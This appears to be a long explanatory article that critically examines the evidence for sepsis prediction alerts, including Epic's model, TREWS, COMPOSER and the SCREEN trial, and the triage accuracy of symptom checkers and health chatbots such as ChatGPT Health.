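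The burden of false alarms differs between hospitals. At MetroHealth, the model would catch about 11 of 18 sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters and raise only about 40 false alarms. A hospital can't predict its own results from another hospital's. Thresholds in the study ranged from 14 to 37, so one copied from elsewhere could also perform badly. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, but many health systems adopt such tools without doing so.

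### Three definitions of sepsis

A hospital that does run its own test will have to decide what counts as sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, after training it on earlier local patients. They then judged the same scores by three definitions:

- *Sepsis-3* combines signs of a suspected infection with organ damage. Researchers often use it, and version 2 learned to predict it.
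- *SEP-1* is the US Medicare measure of whether hospitals complete a set list of sepsis treatment steps. Its definition of sepsis requires at least two SIRS signs together with organ damage.
- *Adult Sepsis Event* is a definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for tracking sepsis nationally. It requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ damage.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
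|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A company could truthfully quote any of the three AUROCs for the same model and patients. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, 0.94, but a much lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer than half as many patients meet its definition. A buyer who saw only that AUROC might expect fewer false alarms, but about 14 of every 15 alerts would be wrong under SEP-1.

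The AUROC also depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission. Many of these patients were presumably at little risk of sepsis, and giving them low scores can raise a model's AUROC. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, whom doctors are more likely to need help assessing.

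Dutta and colleagues also report that accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they excluded scores generated after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had already defined the start of Sepsis-3 as the time of the culture or antibiotics. Excluding scores generated after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75, although another measure of accuracy improved. Wong and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that version 2 can warn doctors before they act.

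### Counting patients or counting predictions

Researchers can also get very different results by changing what they count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in two ways. They used the general version of the model, which had not been trained on local patients, and an alert threshold of 25.

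The per-patient analysis used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each correct one. An hourly analysis then tested whether each score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

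If a patient triggers alerts on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, and develops sepsis just after the last one, the per-patient analysis counts Thursday's alert as a success and leaves out the earlier two, though a nurse would have to respond to all three. The model also looks more accurate than it is because patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm. They stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

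Many hospitals mute alerts for a while after staff dismiss one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a false alarm often silenced a later, correct alert. Muting reduces interruptions, but a hospital that uses it should test the model with the mute on.

Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop when they counted individual predictions. Over a 12-hour horizon, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85, and staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. Local training and the details of the analysis may explain some of the difference from Tufts. Counting by patient makes sense if an alert adds someone to a watchlist once, but the hourly figures are closer to what nurses will experience if they have to respond to every alert.

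### The wider record of Epic's tools

Researchers at Northwell Health pooled independent tests of several Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). TechTarget reports that they found 22 studies from January 2018 to August 2025, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. The other models' averages ranged from 0.62, for predicting missed appointments, to 0.79, for predicting death or an unplanned move to intensive care.

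Average accuracy was consistently lower than Epic had reported. For the models that predict sepsis, readmission and the need for end-of-life care, it was below the lower end of Epic's confidence interval. The studies varied widely in their methods and patients, so the average of 0.65 is a poor guide to accuracy at any single hospital, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why so many results were lower than Epic's.

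Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, that its current sepsis model had since done well at four health systems, and that it already advises customers to test and adapt its models locally. This is a reasonable defence of version 2, since the review's search ended before Wong and colleagues published their results. It does not apply to the care of patients at the organisations that were still using version 1 when the search ended.

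## Do sepsis alerts save lives?

An alert can save a patient only if it arrives before doctors act, it changes what they do, and the patient survives because treatment came earlier. Few patients may meet all three conditions. The example below starts with 1,000 people with sepsis, 100 of whom would die without an alert. Its numbers are illustrative, except that the 7% is based on the University of Michigan's test of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model.

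| Step | Assumption | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | | 1,000 |
| Flagged before clinicians act | 7% | 70 |
| Get different care because of the alert | Half of those flagged | 35 |
| Survive because of the different care | Risk of death falls by 4 percentage points | 1.4 |

On these assumptions, the alerts prevent 1.4 of the 100 deaths. A trial would need roughly 700,000 people with sepsis in each group to detect such a small difference reliably.

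A more accurate model raises the second number in the table, and a better response from staff raises the third. If a tool flagged 300 patients in time and staff changed the care of 240 of them, it would prevent almost 10 deaths. But neither improvement changes how much patients benefit from earlier treatment.

The table also leaves out people without sepsis. For every 1,000 patients with sepsis, the Michigan model flagged about 2,400 without it. If half of those 2,400 were treated unnecessarily, and one in a thousand of those treated died from the treatment, the alerts would cause 1.2 deaths and cancel most of the benefit.

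The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to check published results. Suppose a study reports that alerts prevented 20 deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis. If earlier treatment lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points, the alerts must have led to earlier treatment for 500 of those patients.

### A simple rule in five Saudi hospitals

The best evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from the SCREEN trial, which did not use machine learning. Its alert followed qSOFA, a rule based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. When a patient showed two of these three signs within 12 hours, the system sent their nurses and doctors a message with prompts to examine the patient and consider tests, fluids and antibiotics.

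For *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2025), Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues randomly divided 45 wards into nine groups. At first the software recorded alerts on every ward without showing them to anyone. About every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible in another group of wards, until they were visible on all 45. This stepped-wedge trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the researchers analysed 60,055 admissions.

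On wards with visible alerts, 937 of 29,442 patients (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards with hidden alerts. Yet after statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

Both results can be right, because most patients with hidden alerts came early in the trial and most patients with visible alerts came late, after the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the hidden-alert group. An invented example shows how this difference can hide a benefit.

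| | Hidden alerts | Visible alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the trial | 224 deaths among 8,000 patients (2.8%) | 48 deaths among 2,000 patients (2.4%) |
| Late in the trial | 80 deaths among 2,000 patients (4.0%) | 272 deaths among 8,000 patients (3.4%) |
| Whole trial | 304 deaths among 10,000 patients (3.0%) | 320 deaths among 10,000 patients (3.2%) |

In each period, the risk of death is about 15% lower with visible alerts, but combining the periods makes the alerts look slightly harmful. Adjusting for time is therefore correct in principle. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* also specified the type of model in advance. But the result depends on how well that model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic, which did not hit every ward equally. Some wards became intensive care units for part of the trial, and the researchers had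 to exclude those wards' data for those months.

If the adjusted result is right, the alerts prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, or about 5 per 1,000. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and puts it at one death per 1,000 patients. That figure comes from the unadjusted difference of 0.1 percentage points, which favoured the group whose alerts were hidden. Saving one life per 206 patients would be an excellent result for a pop-up message, so the better reason for doubt is that the effect may not be real.

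The changes in care look small for such a large effect. About 15% of patients on the visible-alert wards triggered an alert, so preventing 5 deaths per 1,000 patients means saving about 3 in 100 of those who triggered one. Among patients who triggered alerts, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was hidden. For new antibiotics, the figures were 80.8% and 72.2%. Even if the extra fluids and extra antibiotics went to different people, only about 16 in 100 received additional treatment, and their risk of death would have had to fall by about 20 percentage points to explain the effect. This is a rough check, since other patients may have received the same treatment sooner or had closer attention from their nurses.

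The other outcomes were mixed. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure (adjusted relative risk 0.86), which fits earlier treatment. But emergency calls for cardiac arrest and similar crises became more common (adjusted odds ratio 1.24), as did new dialysis or similar kidney treatment (1.20) and infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30). Sensible Medicine attributes these increases to overtreatment. That is plausible for *C. difficile*, which often follows antibiotics, but the trial can't show whether overtreatment explains the other increases.

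Sensible Medicine also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. Anyone who went home within 90 days counted as a survivor, even if they died the following week.

### Randomised trials of machine learning alerts

Trials of machine learning alerts have mostly measured how quickly patients received treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies of AI tools that clinicians used while caring for adults, including four on sepsis. Only one of the nine was a randomised trial with deaths as its main outcome, and it was not about sepsis.

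Two of the four sepsis studies were randomised. One of them, *Real-time machine learning-assisted sepsis alert enhances the timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Kijpaisalratana and Saoraya), took place in an emergency department in Thailand. With the alert, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60.1% without it. This is a real improvement in care, but its effect would be hard to see in death rates. If treatment within the hour lowered the risk of death by 4 percentage points for each additional patient who received it, the alert would prevent about 3 deaths per 1,000 patients with sepsis, too few for a trial in a single emergency department to detect.

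The other randomised trial gives the best evidence for Epic's first model. The MetroHealth system randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care or to care with Epic's sepsis warning. According to RT Magazine, the warning went to pharmacists as well as physicians. Taj and colleagues report that patients in the warning group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days versus 22.5).

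That last measure matters to patients, but it combines survival with time in hospital, so a difference of 1.6 days does not show that fewer people died. The pharmacists could also account for part of the benefit, because they can prepare antibiotics while the doctor is still with another patient. A hospital that switched on Epic's alert without involving pharmacists might not get the same result.

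A larger trial in children found no meaningful benefit from alerts. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a stepped-wedge trial in four paediatric emergency departments. Machine learning models flagged children who did not yet have septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, but were likely to develop it. The researchers hoped this would lead to more children being treated before shock began. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, reports that about 39% of children received the treatment whether or not clinicians could see the alert. The alert also made no material difference to how many children developed shock or how soon they got antibiotics.

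### TREWS, COMPOSER and the Prisma Health study

The most impressive claims that alerts reduce deaths come from studies that did not assign alerts at random. TREWS, a machine learning system from Johns Hopkins University, became widely known through headlines such as Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. The study behind the headline monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged. It compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time.

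Patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly may differ from those whose alerts aren't. A doctor may quickly confirm an alert for a patient with a high fever and an obvious infection, but hesitate over a patient with cancer, heart failure and vague symptoms. The second patient is more likely to die, with or without the alert. The researchers could adjust for differences that appeared in the medical records, but not for everything that made a doctor hesitate. The comparison also didn't include hospitals without TREWS, so it can't show how many people would have died without the system.

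The researchers also had an interest in the result. Suchi Saria, whose laboratory developed TREWS, founded Bayesian Health to sell it and spoke to Scientific American as the company's chief executive. A company press release was the source of the claim that TREWS cut false alerts by a factor of 10. Saria said that medicine needs "rigorous data and prospective studies" before hospitals adopt such tools widely, and the TREWS study was prospective and much larger than most. It is still weaker evidence that the alerts saved lives than that clinicians will respond to a well-designed alert, since they evaluated 89% of the alerts.

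COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, withholds an alert when a patient differs too much from those in its training data. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis patients at two emergency departments before and after COMPOSER's launch, with 5,065 patients from the 23 months before and 1,152 from the five months after. The software alerted nurses, who told a doctor immediately in about 55% of cases.

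The in-hospital death rate fell from 10.3% before the launch to 9.5% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers report a larger, statistically significant reduction of 1.9 points because they compared the 9.5% with a forecast. Their model, which took account of season, patient volume and other factors, predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. More than half of the reported reduction therefore comes from the predicted rise. The forecast may be right, since sepsis deaths tend to be higher in winter and the launch was in December, but the researchers had no similar hospitals without COMPOSER to check it against.

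Again, care changed less than the fall in deaths would suggest. Compared with the forecast, the share of patients receiving antibiotics on time rose by 1.8 percentage points, and the share receiving every step on the hospital's sepsis list rose by 5 percentage points. These changes would have to be extraordinarily effective to account for 1.9 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The fall in deaths was also significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers call for randomised trials at several centres.

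Epic has cited an even larger reduction in deaths, from a hospital in South Carolina. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) describes a 746-bed Prisma Health hospital that first ran version 1 of Epic's model silently, then had it alert staff to scores of 5 or more. Among patients who reached that score before receiving suitable antibiotics, deaths fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjustment, the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44% lower (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.80).

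An unadjusted fall of 8.4 points would mean 84 fewer deaths per 1,000 of these patients. They are the patients most likely to benefit from an alert, so the effect should be larger than among all patients with sepsis. But to explain the whole fall, the alert would have had to lower each patient's risk by more than 8 points on average, even if it changed the care of every one of them. Anything else that improved at the hospital between the two periods would also make the alert look more effective. The 44% is more useful for selling the alert, but Cull and colleagues call their study "hypothesis generating", which is fair.

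### How finding milder cases makes death rates fall

A hospital's sepsis death rate can fall even if the hospital saves no more lives. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 20 die. The next year it installs an alert, and doctors also recognise sepsis in 25 people with milder illness, one of whom dies. The hospital now reports 21 deaths among 125 patients, and its death rate has fallen from 20% to 16.8%. But the same number of people died in both years, because in the first year the hospital recorded one of the 21 deaths under another diagnosis.

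One way to check for this is to count deaths per day or per emergency visit, since alerts don't change the number of either. A rough version of this check is possible with COMPOSER's figures and with those in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which examined a purchased model in two children's emergency departments. Alerts there prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the child.

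| | Before the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **COMPOSER** | | |
| Patients with sepsis per day | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Share of them who died | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Sepsis deaths per day | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| **Paediatric emergency departments** | | |
| Children with sepsis per 1,000 visits | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Share of them who died | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Sepsis deaths per 100,000 visits | 16.8 | 15.7 |

In both places, the number of deaths hardly changed, and the death rate fell mostly because clinicians recorded more sepsis. The alerts may still have helped. COMPOSER's launch coincided with winter, when more people probably did have sepsis, and keeping deaths level would then be an achievement. Patients were also about as sick, on average, before and after the launch. But COMPOSER's researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a blood culture and given several days of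 antibiotics, so an alert that prompts these steps can increase the number of recorded cases.

The paediatric researchers found no statistically significant difference in deaths and did not claim to have reduced them. Children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although the difference for antibiotics was borderline.

Pooling studies does not remove such problems. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies that reported deaths and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (relative risk 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). The results were fairly consistent, and a statistical test showed no sign that unfavourable studies were missing. But only one of the 22 studies in the review, the MetroHealth trial, was randomised. If most of the others share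 a bias, the pooled result will share it too, and the narrow confidence interval will make the result look more certain than it is.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. About 14% of the patients died, so a 19% reduction means about 27 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. If earlier treatment lowers the risk of death by 4 percentage points, alerts would have had to change the care of about two-thirds of patients with sepsis to achieve that reduction. Many of the alerts were also quite unlike the AI products companies now sell. Ten of the 22 studies tested manual alerts, such as an announcement in the emergency department.

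Kim and colleagues rated most of the studies as having a low risk of bias. Taj and colleagues explain that a low rating on the scale they used means a study is comparable to a well-conducted randomised trial. So many before-and-after studies seem unlikely to meet that standard. Studies of machine learning alerts often do not measure deaths at all. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies from emergency departments, only three of which measured what happened to patients' care or health.

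### SEP-1 and deaths

Medicare gives US hospitals another reason to watch how they treat sepsis. Since October 2015, it has required them to report how many patients with severe sepsis receive every step in SEP-1, its measure of sepsis care. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate in the blood (a high level can show that organs are short of oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate must also receive at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight. Some patients need further steps within six hours. If staff miss any required step, the patient's case counts as a failure.

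SEP-1 is a process measure, and it would be a good one if patients were more likely to survive when hospitals improved on it. In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) examined 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals from 2013 to 2017. They identified patients throughout by an order for a blood culture and the same clinical signs, such as an abnormal temperature and failing kidneys, to avoid counting milder cases as doctors became more alert to sepsis.

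The share of patients given a lactate test rose from 55% at the start of the period to 77% at the end, with a jump when SEP-1 began. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics also rose, but it was already rising before SEP-1, which did not speed it up. The share of patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice was 20.3% before SEP-1 and 20.4% afterwards.

Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, while discharges to hospices rose from 6.3% to 7.2% over the same period. Counting only hospital deaths would have made SEP-1 appear to save lives, when more patients were dying elsewhere. SCREEN also counted only hospital deaths. It excluded patients who had agreed at admission to forgo full life support, which should reduce the problem, but other patients may have made that choice later.

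SEP-1 took effect everywhere at once, so Rhee and colleagues could not compare hospitals with and without it. After they adjusted for existing trends, the odds ratio for death or hospice discharge immediately after SEP-1 began was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.29. That interval is compatible with either a meaningful benefit or a meaningful harm. The individual steps may also differ in value. Prompt antibiotics could help many patients while a repeat lactate test helps few, but SEP-1 gives a hospital no more credit for one than for the other.

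### AI feedback on SEP-1

A trial in San Diego shows how an AI tool can improve performance on SEP-1 without clear evidence that patients benefit. Hospitals usually pay staff to read medical records and decide whether each patient received every step SEP-1 requires, so doctors may learn the result long after they have forgotten the patient. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes the trial, in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, judged each case when the patient was discharged. The model agreed with expert reviewers 92% of the time.

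The researchers randomly assigned all 66 eligible emergency doctors at two hospitals to receive targeted feedback based on these judgements or to continue as usual. Doctors received the feedback after a patient was discharged, so it could help only the patients they treated later. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the doctors treated 301 patients to whom SEP-1 applied.

| | Usual process | AI feedback |
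|---|---|---|
| Patients | 121 | 180 |
| Received every SEP-1 step | 70.1% | 82.9% |
| Fluid step not completed | 16 (13.2%) | 3 (1.7%) |

The model-based estimate of the improvement was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Most of it came from the fluid step, which the researchers describe as sensitive to documentation. For example, a nurse might give a patient all the required fluid but fail to record when the last bag finished. The hospital would fail SEP-1 for that patient, and better records alone would change the result to a pass. Some doctors may also have started giving fluid they would previously have withheld. Either change would raise the compliance rate, so the rate alone cannot show which one occurred.

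Deaths within 30 days and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly, but the trial was far too small for this to mean much. If the risk of death fell by 4 percentage points for each of the 13 additional patients per 100 who received every step, the feedback would prevent about 5 deaths per 1,000 patients. A trial would need more than 50,000 patients in each group to detect that difference.

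The difference in compliance is also less certain than readers might expect from a randomised trial. Two physicians who rated the trial for a McMaster University service questioned its methods. One pointed out that the doctors knew which group they were in, which could have influenced which patients they took on, and that the feedback group had 180 patients while the other group had only 121. Feedback may also have changed how doctors documented infection, which partly determines which patients are included in SEP-1. But the imbalance in patient numbers could also have arisen by chance, since there were 66 doctors and some see more patients with sepsis than others.

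If the tool replaces hours of reading records at 92% agreement with experts, it could still be worth having because it saves the hospital money, whether or not patients do better. But a hospital that bought it to prevent deaths would be relying on SEP-1 compliance as a surrogate for survival, and the national figures give little reason to trust that surrogate.

### Does an alert need a team behind it?

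A common explanation for disappointing results is that hospitals install the software without providing staff to respond to its alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It contrasts this with TREWS, which nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design. Taj and colleagues similarly conclude that the benefit of AI tools seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do about it as on the model's accuracy.

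The strongest support comes from a programme for hospital patients who are getting worse for any reason, including sepsis. A model scored patients every hour at 19 US hospitals, and remote nurses reviewed the alerts before contacting ward staff. Hospitals joined at different times, so researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started. Taj and colleagues report that the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or about 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. The hospitals were not randomised, but comparing them over the same period is much more reliable than comparing one hospital with its own past.

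Another study compared patients whose deterioration scores were just above and just below an alert threshold. When a score passed the threshold, a nurse and a physician met to discuss the patient. The two groups were almost equally ill, so a sudden difference between them probably came from the alert and the meeting. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation* reports that patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation in care. That result applies only to patients near the threshold. Staff decide when to escalate care, so fewer escalations do not necessarily mean that patients were healthier.

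Other results fit the explanation less well. In SCREEN, alerts went to ordinary ward nurses and doctors, who acknowledged nearly three-quarters of them. Calls to the hospitals' rapid response teams were no more common with visible alerts, so if the alerts saved lives, they apparently did so without a special team. In the trial of remote monitoring after sepsis, staff responded to almost every alert, but patients did not benefit overall.

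None of these studies tested the explanation directly, because each introduced the alert and its response together or studied only one kind of response. A hospital that adds a team of experienced nurses might save lives even if the nurses chose whom to visit without software. To separate the two effects, researchers could randomly assign wards to one of four arrangements: usual care, the alert alone, the team alone, or both. If the alert worked only with a team, wards with both would do better than wards with the team alone, while wards with only the alert would do no better than usual care. The trial would need to be at least as large as SCREEN, and probably much larger, since each arrangement would have only a quarter of the patients.

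## Do symptom checkers and chatbots get people to the right care?

A sepsis alert goes to a trained nurse or doctor, but advice from a symptom checker or chatbot goes to someone who is unwell and usually has no medical training. That person has to describe the problem, understand the answer and decide what to do. The advice is a form of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where. A tool under-triages when it advises less urgent care than the person needs, and over-triages when it advises more.

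*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot triage, cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five were about the user's own symptoms or condition, so even a small error rate could affect many people.

### How the tools reach their advice

A traditional symptom checker is a questionnaire. Many of these tools estimate how likely each possible condition is and update the estimate after every answer. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 people who report a headache have bleeding around the brain. The app asks whether the pain reached its worst within a minute. If 90% of people with such bleeding say yes, and 5% of other people do, then a yes raises the probability from 0.2% to about 3.5%:

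(0.002 × 0.9) ÷ (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 0.035

Bleeding is still unlikely, but it is so dangerous that the app should send this person to hospital.

A large language model is trained on huge amounts of text to write plausible replies. It has no fixed list of conditions or questions, so people can describe their symptoms in their own words. But its replies may not include a question about how quickly a headache came on, and a user who doesn't know that this matters may not mention it.

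Some products combine the two methods. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) describe a questionnaire and a chat version from their company, Infermedica. A language model handles the conversation in the chat version, but both use the same engine to calculate probabilities.

### Results on written cases

Researchers test these tools in three main ways, each closer to real use than the one before.

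| Test | Who describes the symptoms | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Researchers, who enter a prepared description | Whether people can describe their symptoms and act on the advice |
| Lay users | Members of the public, who imagine they have the symptoms in a written case | Pain, fear and what happens afterwards |
| Real patients followed up | People who are actually ill | What would have happened without the tool, unless there is a control group |

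Much of the evidence comes from written cases, which are the cheapest way to test these tools. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies of 48 symptom checkers, from before language-model chatbots became popular. Half of the studies used simulated cases. Average triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across studies. The tools were much worse at diagnosis, listing the right condition first in only 19% to 38% of cases.

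Accuracy varied widely between apps. In one of those studies, the triage accuracy of 23 symptom checkers on the same 45 cases ranged from 33% to 78%. Accuracy also varied with the type of problem. In two studies the apps handled emergencies better than milder problems, but in a study of eye conditions one app got 39% of emergencies right and 88% of the other cases.

A newer review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), covers 19 studies and adds two useful comparisons.

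| Who made the triage decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symptom checker apps | 11.5% to 90.0% |
| Large language models | 57.8% to 76.0% |
| Laypeople without either | 47.3% to 62.4% |

The best apps did much better than laypeople relying on their own judgement, and the worst did much worse. Language models were more consistent, but only modestly better than laypeople. The studies used different cases, so these comparisons are rough. The reviewers conclude that people should judge such tools by who will use them and for what, rather than recommend or discourage them in general.

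### Results with people in the loop

An accurate tool helps only if it improves the user's decision. In March 2024, researchers in Berlin tested this with 600 people in Germany. Each participant read a description written by a real patient who was deciding whether to seek care, and then chose emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care for that patient. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker app, and chose again.

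Ada's advice raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT's advice made no difference (54.8% before and 54.2% afterwards). The researchers picked Ada because it was one of the best apps in earlier tests, so the result is weak evidence about other apps. They also showed people finished advice rather than letting them use the tools. People might have gained less from Ada if they had needed to answer its questions themselves. Since nobody talked to ChatGPT either, a bad conversation cannot explain its result, and its advice must have been less accurate, less clear or less persuasive than Ada's.

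An Oxford trial let people talk to the chatbots themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

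When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models did far better than the people who used them.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

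The gap between models and users is about 60 percentage points for naming a condition but only about 12 points for choosing care, the more important task for triage. Because the models were not very good at choosing care themselves, more than four in ten users would still have made the wrong choice even if they had all passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly.

### Where the conversations failed

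Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions. The models mentioned at least one in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when they were given the full scenario. So roughly 26 of the 60 points were lost because the model never suggested a relevant condition, and the other 34 or so because the user didn't name one even though the model had.

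Missing information explains much of the first loss. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant information. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Bean told NPR in Riddle's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that doctors are trained to ask about symptoms patients might not think to mention.

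The second loss came partly from users having to choose between correct and incorrect suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users then named, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the same headache, caused by bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

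Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, which companies might hope would reveal such problems at lower cost. The simulated patients chose the right care 57% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and their scores were at best weakly related to real people's scores on the same scenarios. A chatbot that passes a test with simulated patients could therefore still fail with real ones.

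The participants were not ill, and the models are now old. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). Follow-up questions should reduce the first loss, but would not by themselves help users choose between suggestions.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it from January 9 to 11, when it ran on gpt-5-mini thinking. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), became widely known for finding that the chatbot recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

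The researchers wrote 60 cases and entered 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and gender. But the 51.6% comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The chatbot made no mistakes on a separate set of four emergencies that were more obvious.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
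| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Across all six conditions, the chatbot under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage measures how many real emergencies it would miss, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The results do show a weakness with patients who are getting worse but do not yet look desperately ill. In the asthma case, the chatbot noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that in one asthma response, the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

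ChatGPT Health also over-triaged mild problems, advising patients who could safely have stayed at home to see a doctor 65% of the time. The figure was 95% when the message described only symptoms and history, and 34% when it included measurements such as blood tests. Most people at home have no such measurements, so the 95% figure may be closer to ordinary use, though it comes from only four conditions.

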